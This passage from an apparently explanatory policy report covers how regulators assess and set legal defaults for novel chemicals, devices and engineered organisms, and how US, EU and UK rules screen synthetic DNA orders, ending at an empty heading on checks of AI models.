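- **Survival.** Do its spores last longer in soil than the parent's? Researchers can put both strains in containers of soil and count the survivors over several months.
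- **Spread.** Can wind, water or animals carry it further than the parent, or can it live in new places?
- **Gene transfer.** Could it pass the altered DNA to other microbes, and would the DNA help them? Deletions offer little to pass on, but the moved gene might now sit in a stretch of DNA that transfers easily.
- **Reversibility.** If something went wrong, could anyone find the bacteria and remove them?

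Small failure rates matter because microbes are so numerous. Suppose the laboratory adds a kill switch, a genetic circuit meant to destroy any cell that leaves the panel, and it fails in one cell in 100 million. If a trillion cells washed out of a large building, about 10,000 would survive. They may be harmless if they compete poorly with wild bacteria, but otherwise they could start a lasting population.

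The comparison works best when the changes are few and independent. King and colleagues' phages each differed from their template in many places, so an assessor could not simply add up the effects of the changes and would need to test the whole phage.

Comparison with a known counterpart would fail for mirror bacteria. A mirror version of *E. coli* would have the same genes in the same order as ordinary *E. coli*, so the comparison would look unusually strong. But it would be badly misleading, because the natural defences that control ordinary *E. coli* might not work on the mirror version.

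### Can a few properties sort anything?

Since each method fails for some kinds of novelty, one proposal is to start with properties that can be checked in almost any invention: whether it persists, replicates, moves easily through the environment, acts at low doses, or causes irreversible effects. Regulators could demand more evidence from inventions with more of these properties. The EU's class for "very persistent, very mobile" chemicals already works partly this way. A chemical counts as very persistent if its half-life in fresh water is more than 60 days.

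The opposing view is that hazard depends too much on use and exposure for any short list to work. Titanium dioxide poses a different problem as fine dust in a factory than as pigment in dried paint. A panel with living spores might be fine on a garden wall but unwise in a hospital. On this view, assessors should start with who will be exposed to the invention, how, and in what quantity.

Familiar cases give some support to both sides.

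| | Persists | Replicates | Mobile | Potent | Hard to undo | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC refrigerants | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Damaged the ozone layer |
| Thalidomide | No | No | No | Yes, in the embryo | Yes, for those injured | Severe birth defects |
| Table salt | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, in groundwater | Limited, mostly at high concentrations |
| Mirror bacterium | Probably | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Possibly catastrophic, but nobody has made one |

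CFCs are the best argument for a list. Engineers adopted them in the 1930s because they were neither flammable nor very toxic, so they would have passed most conventional hazard tests. But they were persistent and mobile enough to reach the upper atmosphere, and a regulator using the list would at least have asked where they ended up. The list would have been less help with thalidomide, the best argument against it, because the drug breaks down within days and does not spread. Nobody knew how potent it was in embryos until affected babies were born. Potency is on the list, but assessors can estimate it only with the methods above, so the list has the same weaknesses.

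Salt has nearly the same profile as CFCs, so a list would also flag many fairly harmless things. This is tolerable if a flag leads to a few more questions, but unreasonable if it leads to a ban.

Persistence, mobility and replication are themselves predictors of exposure, so the objection about exposure is weaker than it first appears. These properties indicate how far an invention could travel beyond its intended use. The critics are right, however, that they are a poor guide to the intended use itself. For example, a drug that people swallow needs toxicity tests however quickly it breaks down.

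General properties therefore seem useful for deciding what to examine first and how tightly to contain it in the meantime, but not for declaring anything safe. Bennekou and colleagues similarly accept more uncertainty in read-across when assessors are setting priorities than when they are making a final decision about risk. Of the five properties, replication probably deserves the most weight, because the maker of something that copies itself cannot limit exposure just by limiting production.

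## What should the law do with something nobody has classified?

Assessing an invention can take years, and its maker may want to start selling it before the assessment is finished. A default rule determines what the law permits in the meantime. The four main defaults differ in what the maker must supply and in what happens if the regulator does nothing.

| Default | Example | What the maker must supply | If the regulator does nothing |
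|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed until shown harmful | Chemicals already on sale in the US in 1976 | Nothing | Sales continue |
| Notify and wait | New chemicals in the US | A notice and any data the maker already has | The maker keeps waiting |
| No data, no market | Chemicals in the EU | Test data, with more required at higher tonnages | Production can usually start after three weeks |
| Highest class until reclassified | Medical devices in the US | Evidence that the device is safe and effective | The device stays off the market |

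### Allowed until shown harmful

Most products don't need pre-market review, an assessment that must be completed before sale. This saves everyone money, and since most new products are harmless, people usually get the benefits sooner with little harm. It becomes a problem when a product is harmful, because the government then has to prove the harm.

When Congress passed TSCA, the main US chemicals law, in 1976, it let about 62,000 existing chemicals, including asbestos, stay on sale without new tests. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to protect adequately against the risk. The last type of asbestos still being imported remained legal until the EPA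 banned it in 2024.

Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, but an agency would still have a much weaker case against an unstudied material than it had against asbestos, which was one of the best-documented industrial hazards in the world.

### Notify and wait

New chemicals face a stricter default. The U.S. Code's *Toxic Substances Control* (2016) requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making one. Toxic-Free Future, a campaign group, says in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* that under the original law, the company could start production if the agency took no action in that time. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that the agency made risk determinations on about 20% of submissions and "dropped" the other 80%, which could then go to market.

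Since 2016 the EPA has had to reach a finding on every notice. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or ban the chemical. If it has too little information to judge, it must limit the chemical by order, often until the company supplies test results. The company can go ahead freely only if the agency finds the chemical "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. JD Supra's *TSCA Reform* adds that the agency can't consider costs in judging the risk. If the EPA misses its deadline, which it can extend to 180 days, it must refund the company's fee and still make the finding.

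The company does not have to run any tests before it files. According to a U.S. Senate report, the EPA fills gaps in the data with read-across from similar chemicals and computer models, which are least reliable for unusual molecules. Once production starts, the chemical goes on an official inventory. Other companies can then make it without notifying anyone, unless the EPA has designated their use a significant new use.

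The 2016 change had a large effect on makers. According to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that advises chemical companies, the EPA now regulates nearly all the new chemicals it reviews in some way. The change's effect on health is unknown, because nobody has counted how many of the chemicals dropped before 2016 turned out to be harmful. Reviews have also become slow. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reported 571 submissions waiting in June.

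Republicans in Congress proposed loosening the law in early 2026. The Senate committee's summary, quoted in Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026), called the current process "both uncertain and costly" and said it discouraged new chemicals. The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026) reports that Democrats said the changes would harm public health. Hill Heat's *The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act of 2026* (2026), which is critical of the Senate draft, reports that the EPA would need to find a toxic risk "more likely than not" before regulating it. After the November elections, Aidala expected the outgoing Congress to make no substantive changes, though it might renew the fees that help pay for reviews (*The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both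 Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

### No data, no market

The EU's REACH law makes companies responsible for producing safety data. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data before putting it on the market. The law requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

The EU's chemicals agency registers a substance after checking that the file contains the required data. It doesn't have to find the substance safe, and the company can usually begin three weeks after submitting the file. American law requires a finding of safety but sets no minimum data. An unusual substance could get through either system. In Europe it might pass standard tests that were not designed to detect its particular harm, and in the United States regulators might clear it because of a model's mistaken prediction.

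REACH has at least produced information on more than 20,000 substances, many of which had been on sale for decades with little public data. Some of it is inferred from similar substances (read-across) rather than from new tests, but it gives assessors more related substances to compare the next one with.

### Too small to count

Neither system covers much of what a laboratory makes. EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* says that companies need not notify the agency of chemicals they make "only in small quantities" and solely for research. EPA's *Research and Development (R&D) Exemption* adds that companies do not have to apply for the exemption. The 1986 rule in the Federal Register sets no weight limit and defines small quantities as no more than the research needs. The company must warn the people working with a chemical about any health risks that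 it or EPA has reason to suspect.

An untested chemical may have no known risks to warn anyone about. A parallel rule on significant new uses, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Conditions for research and development exemption*, lets laboratories skip reviewing risk information if they follow prudent practices for chemicals of unknown toxicity.

In Europe, ECHA's *Guidance on PPORD* (2013) defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) notes that such research is also exempt from the EU's restrictions on particular substances. A company developing a product or process can qualify for a separate exemption for larger amounts. Britain kept this arrangement after leaving the EU, and HSE's *Research and Development (PPORD)* says the product-development exemption lasts five years.

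A self-driving laboratory that makes 200 new substances a day, one gram of each, would make 73,000 substances a year, weighing 73 kilograms in total. None of them would need registration, because the threshold applies to each substance separately and one gram is a millionth of it.

This is mostly sensible, because chemists have to make a substance before they can test it, and a rule that required test data first would stop the research that produces the data. But weight is a poor guide to exposure for very potent drugs such as the fentanyl analogues.

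Weight is even less useful for organisms. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, but with unlimited food one cell would reach a tonne after only 60 doublings. REACH does not treat living organisms as chemical substances, and most laws on engineered microbes rely on containment rather than weight. Any general rule for unclassified inventions would likewise have to exempt research on organisms only when it is done in suitable containment.

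### Highest class until reclassified

American law puts a medical device with no predecessor in class III by default, alongside pacemakers, however simple the device is. Most new devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one legally on sale. A device with no such equivalent would normally need full approval. According to MedTech Dive (2026), full approval took nearly 599 days on average in the first half of 2026, though a few very slow cases raised that figure. An ordinary 510(k) took about 156 days.

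The De Novo route can move a device out of class III. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* describes it as a request to classify a device that has no predecessor but that known controls can make reasonably safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it puts the device in class I or II and creates a new classification for it. The classification can include "special controls", such as particular bench tests or label warnings, according to the trade site MedDeviceGuide. Makers of later devices of the same kind can use the ordinary 510(k) route, with the first device as the predecessor.

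FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives these results for its device centre, as of 30 June 2026:

| Fiscal year of request | Received | Decided | Granted | Average days to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 96 | 83 | 37 | 270 |
| 2024 | 78 | 72 | 29 | 248 |
| 2025 | 68 | 50 | 28 | 278 |

The 2025 requests took an average of 278 days. The FDA had the file for 132 of those days, and applicants spent most of the rest answering questions. Twelve of the requests were still undecided, so the average will probably rise. Many requests that the FDA did not grant ended because the applicant withdrew or stopped responding.

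The route used to be slower. Requests from fiscal year 2009 took an average of 651 days, compared with 186 for those from 2013. A 2012 law probably helped by letting makers apply directly instead of first failing an ordinary 510(k) review.

### A De Novo route for materials and organisms

A similar system could put any material or organism without a tested relative in the strictest class, then let its maker propose controls that would justify a lower one. Its main advantage is that each decision would create a category. The FDA creates a new device class within about a year of each successful request, while the EU took 15 years to turn a definition of endocrine disruptors into its first criteria. This comparison is unfair to the EU, though, because a device class covers one type of product and a hazard class can cover thousands of chemicals. Narrow classes may still be enough for inventions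 that arrive one at a time.

Medical devices are easier to handle this way because each has a stated use. A new powder might go into paint, batteries or toothpaste, so a regulator would have to approve particular uses, as the EPA does in its orders on nanotubes. The FDA also receives fewer than 100 De Novo requests a year, compared with about 4,000 ordinary notifications. If software designed thousands of unprecedented materials and companies wanted to sell even a tenth of them, the same process would probably stall.

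Comparison with a predecessor can also fail gradually, as each new device differs slightly from the last until the newest has little in common with the one the FDA first examined. The agency cleared the ASR metal-on-metal hip implant through this kind of comparison in 2005, and the manufacturer recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. A similar system for materials would need to limit how far successors could differ from the material first examined.

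Organisms fit less well, because label warnings and use limits cannot control something that spreads by itself. The strictest class should still apply to them, but the tests for leaving it would have to cover survival, spread and gene transfer. Makers must also have a realistic way to pass those tests, which drug makers never had under New Zealand's licensing system.

### Product or process

Any default also needs a trigger, the feature that brings an invention under the rule. A trigger can be process-based, meaning it depends on how someone made the invention, as in the EU's rule on organisms edited with CRISPR. It can also be product-based, meaning it depends on what the invention is or does.

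American biotechnology policy has been product-based in principle since 1986. NSCEB's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, a January 2026 paper by the staff of the biotechnology commission, argues that in practice agencies often start a review because of how a developer made a product. Familiar products then get the same scrutiny as unprecedented ones. The paper recommends sorting products into tiers:

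- familiar products would be exempt or get a fast review;
- products of moderate risk would get a streamlined review;
- novel products would get the most scrutiny.

It also proposes conditional approvals, which would allow limited sales while developers collect more data. For products that fit no existing procedure, it proposes short trials of new review methods. The commission may not have adopted these ideas.

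The staff contrast two cases, but the comparison is little help in deciding whether a product or the process used to make it should trigger regulation. Three agencies reviewed a virus-resistant papaya in two years, and it went on sale in 1998 and saved Hawaii's papaya farms. A mosquito engineered to leave only non-biting male offspring has gone about 15 years without US approval, while Brazil took nine years to approve it. The mosquito was delayed mainly because responsibility for it passed from the USDA to the FDA and then to the EPA, which could happen under either kind of trigger.

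The case for product-based rules is that a gene deletion made with CRISPR is no more hazardous than the same deletion made with radiation. Canada already regulates plants this way, and reviews a plant with a novel trait even if farmers could have bred it conventionally. AI design would be a particularly bad basis for regulation, because the rule would cover GPT-5's new proportions of familiar laboratory reagents but not a dangerous organism that a person had designed.

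But a process is easy to check in advance, while the properties of an unclassified invention may be unknown. The commission's staff partly solve this by making unfamiliarity a reason for scrutiny. Somebody must then decide what counts as familiar, and the staff want agencies to extend past decisions to "substantially similar" products. American courts have struggled to apply that same phrase to drug analogues. The standard would work better with published criteria, such as a list of the traits and host organisms that qualify.

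### Liability and insurance

If a product is released without review, the people it injures can sue. Companies want to avoid paying damages, so they have a reason to take precautions before anything goes wrong, and their insurers can charge more or refuse cover if they take too few. Liability also doesn't require a regulator to predict the hazard.

Legal liability works poorly for slow or widespread harm. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* points out that one company may supply the AI model, another the biological material and a third the laboratory, so it can be hard to say who should have prevented an accident. An organism can also spread to countries where none of the three operates, and by the time an injury appears, its cause may be unclear.

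In most EU countries, a company can also escape strict product liability if scientific knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. This defence is most useful to makers of the least understood products. Under the EU's revised rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, claims normally expire ten years after sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, but mesothelioma can take 50 years to appear.

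A small company may also be unable to pay. If a start-up worth $5 million causes $500 million of damage, it will go bankrupt and its victims will get at most 1% of what they are owed. Its owners therefore have little financial reason to guard against damage beyond $5 million. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers need some idea of how often losses happen.

A new kind of product has no record of losses, and even a short record without losses reveals little about the risk. By a standard rule of thumb, after *n* product-years without a loss, the highest plausible annual chance of one is about 3/*n*. If 100 similar products have each been on sale for a year without incident, the chance of a loss could still be as high as 3% a year for each product. If a loss would cost $100 million, the fair annual premium per product could be anything from almost nothing to $3 million. The products may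 also share a flaw, in which case many claims would arrive together. This happened to insurers with asbestos, and the claims helped bring Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the early 1990s.

Nuclear power faced this problem in the 1950s. Insurers had no history of reactor accidents and would cover only $60 million per reactor. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of public money and capped liability at the total. This made the industry possible, but it moved much of the risk of a very large accident from the companies to the public. A similar scheme for engineered organisms would need safety rules, because capping liability would weaken companies' incentive to prevent accidents.

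### The cost of guessing wrong

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow the hypothetical self-healing wall panel now or hold it for two years of tests. The figures here are invented:

- The panel is worth $10 million a year to its users, so holding a harmless one costs $20 million.
- A harmful panel would do $90 million of damage a year, and people would notice after two years of sales.
- If the damage stops when sales stop, it comes to $180 million.
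- If the bacteria have spread and the damage continues for another 20 years, it comes to $1,980 million.

Let *p* be the chance that the panel is harmful, *D* the cost of delaying a harmless panel and *L* the loss from selling a harmful one. Allowing the panel has an expected cost of *pL*. If the tests are perfect, holding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Holding is better when *p* is above *D*/(*D* + *L*). This threshold is 20/200, or 10%, if the damage stops, and 20/2,000, or 1%, if it continues.

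| Chance of harm | Hold | Allow, if damage stops | Allow, if damage continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $19.9 million | $0.9 million | $9.9 million |
| 5% | $19 million | $9 million | $99 million |
| 20% | $16 million | $36 million | $396 million |

At a 5% chance of harm, the regulator should allow the panel if the damage is reversible and hold it if the damage is irreversible. A rule requiring harm to be "more likely than not" sets the threshold at 50%, which would be right only if a harmful panel did no more damage than a two-year delay. The Senate draft's wording may allow a more flexible reading, but a strict reading would suit very few hazards.

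Real tests miss some harmful panels. If they detect only 60% of them, the expected cost of holding a panel with a 5% chance of irreversible harm rises from $19 million to about $59 million, which is still less than the $99 million expected cost of not holding it. If the tests detect nothing, holding costs $118 million, because the regulator pays for the delay and then approves harmful panels anyway. A hold is therefore worth its cost only if someone uses the time to learn about the invention.

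Conditional approval can do better than either default when harm grows with the number of units sold, as with a persistent dust, but it is a bad way to learn about an organism that might spread. Suppose the maker may sell a tenth of the usual number of panels for two years, and that real use reveals any harm the tests would miss. If the damage is lasting but proportional to the number of panels, the expected cost is $27 million, less than half the cost of holding. But if the bacteria multiply, a few panels might do as much damage as all of them, and the expected cost would be about $116 million, more than the cost of allowing full sales.

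Nobody would know the real probability so precisely, and some people would object to putting a dollar value on deaths or extinctions. The calculation is still useful because a regulator only has to judge whether an invention falls above or below the threshold.

### The precautionary principle

Governments adopted a mild version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this version, they should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective protection where damage could be serious or irreversible. REACH is based on this principle. A stricter version forbids an activity until its proponents show that it is safe.

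The best argument for precaution is that a regulator can lift a hold at any time but can't recall an organism or a persistent chemical once it has been released. Makers receive most of the profit from selling early, while the public bears much of the harm, so makers have too little reason to wait. When nobody can estimate the probability or size of a loss, an expected-loss calculation can make a guess look like evidence. A rule that allowed restrictions before harm was proven would have better protected people who relied on early reassurance about asbestos and CFCs.

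The best argument against the precautionary principle is that delay also does harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strict version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Holding back the Agent Orange bacterium, for example, left the poison in the ground. Patients who die waiting for a drug are harder to identify than those it injures, so regulators face less pressure on their behalf. Strict rules for new products can keep older, more harmful ones on sale, since those rarely have to pass the same tests.

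This argument defeats the strict version as a general rule, because nobody can prove that anything is completely safe. It is much weaker against holding back things that reproduce or that nobody could remove, especially when having them sooner would bring little benefit. The default should therefore depend mainly on whether a mistake can be reversed. Under this rule, the self-healing panel would have to wait for tests on its spores, while the same panel without bacteria could go on sale under the ordinary law on chemicals and building products.

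## Can the outputs of automated research be screened before anything is made?

A regulator can hold back the self-healing panel for tests only if it knows the panel exists. The research exemptions let a laboratory make thousands of new substances without telling anyone, and the first successful batch of a new organism may already be dangerous. An earlier check would have to take place within the research itself. One such check, synthesis screening, is already widely used. Companies that make DNA or RNA to order check each order and the customer before they make anything.

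### Five places for a check

An automated project offers up to five points at which someone other than the researcher could examine it.

| Point | What a reviewer can see | What a reviewer cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The user's requests and the model's answers | Whether anyone will make the result |
| Design file | The complete sequence or structure | Who will make it, how much, and what it will do if nothing similar has a test record |
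| Order for materials | What the customer is buying, their name and their address | What they will do with it, or what they already have |
| Laboratory run | The actual ingredients, quantities and conditions | Effects that the laboratory's instruments do not measure |
| Publication | The methods and results | Work that nobody publishes |

The most useful time to screen DNA is when it is ordered, because the order includes the exact sequence and most laboratories still buy long DNA instead of making it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the key chokepoint, where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material. An order for chemicals usually provides much less information about the final product, since a solvent, for example, has many uses.

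### How suppliers screen DNA

In 2002 chemists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and private companies began to look for ways to prevent misuse (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Four years later a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly. Suppliers then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders the same way. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it made screening by suppliers a condition of federal research funding.

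Software first looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that screening should flag because they are linked to disease or toxicity. The 2024 rules defined them by "best match", as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains. The supplier's software divided an order into windows of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, and looked for the known sequence closest to each window. If that sequence belonged to a pathogen or toxin on a government list, the window was a sequence of concern, unless it was identical to a sequence in an unregulated organism.

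The exception matters because dangerous microbes share much of their DNA with harmless ones. The anthrax bacterium, for example, shares many genes for routine functions with close relatives that live in ordinary soil. If a customer orders part of a gene that is identical in a soil relative, the software should let it through. It would flag a gene found only in the anthrax bacterium, whether or not that gene helps cause disease.

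A flag usually leads to questions, since many customers have good reasons to buy such DNA, such as vaccine developers who need genes from pathogens. The supplier checks that the customer is who they say they are and has a legitimate use for the order. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) list the customer's institutional email address, employer and delivery address as basic things to check. For riskier sequences, they suggest checking licences and asking the institution's biosafety officer to confirm the work.

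Someone at the supplier then decides whether to fill the order, refuse it or report it. Zakaria and colleagues want suppliers to have a written procedure for this, so that staff pass a doubtful order to an expert instead of quietly filling or rejecting it. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* adds that everyone involved should keep records when a sequence of concern is transferred.

Of the screening steps, the customer check could help most with unfamiliar designs. A supplier who can't tell what a sequence does can still ask who wants it and why. The check helps less when an honest customer has made a mistake, because a respected university with a plausible explanation would pass.

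Synthesis screening was designed to find only some kinds of hazard. The nearly 300 phage genomes that King and colleagues ordered or assembled resembled a harmless laboratory phage, so a supplier would have had little reason to object. A screen would probably also clear the DNA for the self-healing panel, because the bacterium is harmless to people and the software does not assess how long its spores last in soil. Comparing DNA sequences alone would not reveal a mirror bacterium either.

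### The policy of 5 November 2026

Executive Order 14292 required the White House to revise or replace the 2024 screening rules within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers (machines that print DNA inside a laboratory), only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

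To qualify, a supplier must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener, meaning a screening service or program, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The biggest change is that the government will check suppliers' screening, which suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 rules. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences are of concern, and test screeners and suppliers with mock attacks. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, considers the move from voluntary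 to verified screening real progress, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of *Science*'s coverage.

The 2024 rules had already scheduled the reduction in the screening window from 200 nucleotides to 50 for October 2026. A shorter window lets software examine smaller pieces, but it also makes matches harder to interpret, because a 50-nucleotide stretch is more likely than a 200-nucleotide one to be identical in a pathogen and its harmless relatives.

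Benchtop machines have always been hard to regulate through suppliers, because the customer becomes the manufacturer. The 2024 rules covered their sale. The new policy also requires that the machines run only jobs a verified screener has authorised, though it allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This is one of the few existing rules that would stop an automated laboratory at the moment of manufacture, whether a person or software designed the sequence.

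The penalties resemble those in the gain-of-function policy, including the loss of federal funding. The government is phasing in the requirements over 340 days, and they take full effect in October 2027.

Much depends on NIST in the meantime, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy told *Science* that it has a lot to do in little time. If NIST has verified few screeners by October 2027, laboratories may face long waits for DNA from the few approved suppliers. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who raised concerns about mirror cells, also expects much more work for university biosafety officers, but he welcomed the policy as a start that would make misuse harder.

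Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the equipment rule applies only to new machines. Many benchtop synthesisers are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. Biologists can also alter organisms in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. She supports screening as one measure alongside vaccines and hospital preparedness.

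### Private customers and the pending bills

Like the gain-of-function policy, this policy works through federal funding, so private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone because it is simpler, as Esvelt hopes. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

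Two bills in Congress would cover private customers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one of them, S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. It would apply to anyone selling synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, which includes resellers and makers of benchtop machines, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. The bill would also set up audits and adversarial tests of suppliers and order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

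H.R. 10197 is a bipartisan House bill on the security of DNA and RNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce. It was introduced on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). This bill and a second one will expire unless Congress passes them before the new Congress meets in January 2027. NTI, which campaigns for screening, wants the sponsors to combine the two bills for the new Congress. NTI also wants the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years.

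Large American suppliers support a screening law that covers the whole market, which is unusual for an industry facing regulation. They have a commercial interest in it, because they already pay for screening and a law would impose the same cost on competitors that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could therefore entrench the largest firms. They recommend public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers could buy screening instead of building their own systems.

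A law would also last longer than the current policy, which any later administration can rewrite. The 2024 rules lasted about a year before the executive order overrode them, and their replacement will take full effect more than two years after the order.

### Europe and the wider market

The European Union proposed a stricter system in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act that it expects to adopt in 2027. Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, remains voluntary.

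| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Funding policy | Proposed law | Guidance |
| Who must comply | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want their business | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Nobody |
| Benchtop machines | New ones must refuse unauthorised jobs | Must include screening | Should include screening |
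| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding | Up to 5% of annual global revenue | None |

Unlike the American policy, the European proposal would cover private buyers, but member states would enforce it, so suppliers might get stricter audits in some countries than in others. Zakaria and colleagues also point out that governments define sequences of concern differently, so the same order can pass in one place and be flagged in another.

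Most suppliers elsewhere have no legal duty to screen. A map kept by IBBIS, a Swiss-based organisation that develops screening standards, lists more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only 69 of which have publicly identifiable screening arrangements. That share, under 10%, probably understates how much DNA is screened. Some suppliers may screen without advertising it, and the large firms in the industry consortium handle far more orders than a typical small supplier. BGI, a major Chinese supplier, belongs to the consortium although China has no national screening rule.

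American demand may partly substitute for an international agreement. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers must meet its standards if they want federally funded customers. Mehta and Hopkins argue that a rule for the whole American market might reduce the risk from about half of global orders. This assumes that suppliers would screen their other customers too, which is likely for a firm with one ordering system but far from certain.

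*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out one group of funders' targets for screening. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and they want nobody to be able to work out which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. This secrecy is sensible, but it means outsiders will never see the full test results and will have to trust NIST or a similar body to say whether screening works.

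### Resemblance or function

Two sequences can do the same thing without looking much alike, so comparison with known hazards becomes less reliable as designs become more original. One response is to predict what a sequence would do. Zakaria and colleagues suggest that suppliers consider a sequence's likely function, the sequences around it and the design of the whole construct. Mehta and Hopkins expect standards based on function to work better for AI designs than a fixed database.

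The second stage of the 2024 rules would have been a step toward effect-based control. Besides shortening the window, it would have required suppliers to flag sequences known to contribute to toxicity or disease, even if they came from an unlisted organism. This would still have depended on somebody having discovered the effect.

Godbold and colleagues (2025) argue for flagging only sequences with demonstrated pathogenic function. Most of a pathogen's genes do ordinary jobs, such as copying DNA or digesting sugar, and flagging them wastes the supplier's time and delays harmless research. It may also lead staff to assume that flagged sequences are seldom dangerous.

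Predictions of function, like predictions of toxicity, are least reliable for unfamiliar designs. A rule based on demonstrated function would produce fewer false alarms, but it would clear most new designs by default, because a sequence that nobody has tested has no demonstrated function.

Whether a flag should require demonstrated function or only a computer prediction probably depends on what the flag leads to. A prediction is enough reason to ask a customer what a protein is for. Reporting the customer to the FBI based only on a prediction would be hard to justify, and demonstrated function seems the right standard there. NIST could include both standards, with a stronger response when function has been demonstrated.

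### The arithmetic of false alarms

Any screen for rare hazards will produce mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate. Suppose an automated laboratory generates 100,000 designs, of which 100 are hazardous. A screen that flags 95% of the hazardous designs (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of the harmless ones (its specificity) would flag 95 hazardous designs and 1,998 harmless ones.

Suppose a laboratory screens 100,000 designs, of which 100 are hazardous. The screen flags 95 of the hazardous designs and misses five. It also flags 2% of the harmless ones, or 1,998. The laboratory then has 2,093 flagged designs to examine, and only about one in 22 is hazardous.

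| Change to the example | Designs flagged | Hazardous among them | Hazardous designs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,093 | 95 (4.5%) | 5 |
| Specificity rises to 99.9% | 195 | 95 (49%) | 5 |
| Only 10 designs are hazardous | 2,009 | 9 or 10 (0.5%) | 0 or 1 |
| 20 of the 100 hazardous designs are unfamiliar, and the screen catches half of those | 2,084 | 86 (4.1%) | 14 |

Raising the specificity by less than two percentage points removes about 95% of the false alarms, which is a strong argument for Godbold and colleagues' approach when screening for known hazards. The last row is more worrying for automated science. The number of misses nearly triples while the number of flags hardly changes, so a laboratory that watched only its flags would not notice the increase in misses.

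A second check can reduce the number of flagged designs but increase the number of hazardous ones missed. Suppose an expert reviews all 2,093 flagged designs, correctly clears 95% of the harmless ones and mistakenly clears five hazardous ones. About 100 harmless designs and 90 hazardous ones remain flagged, which is manageable, but the number of hazardous designs missed doubles from five to ten.

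For most chemicals and materials, screening only the designs that someone has decided to make also takes far less work than screening everything a model proposes, and it loses little safety. If all of GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals were harmless, a screen with 98% specificity would raise 7,600 false alarms, mostly about materials that nobody will ever make. For the 736 that laboratories did make, it would raise about 15. Pathogen genomes are the exception, because the file itself is close to a recipe for making the pathogen.

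### Checks on AI models and design files

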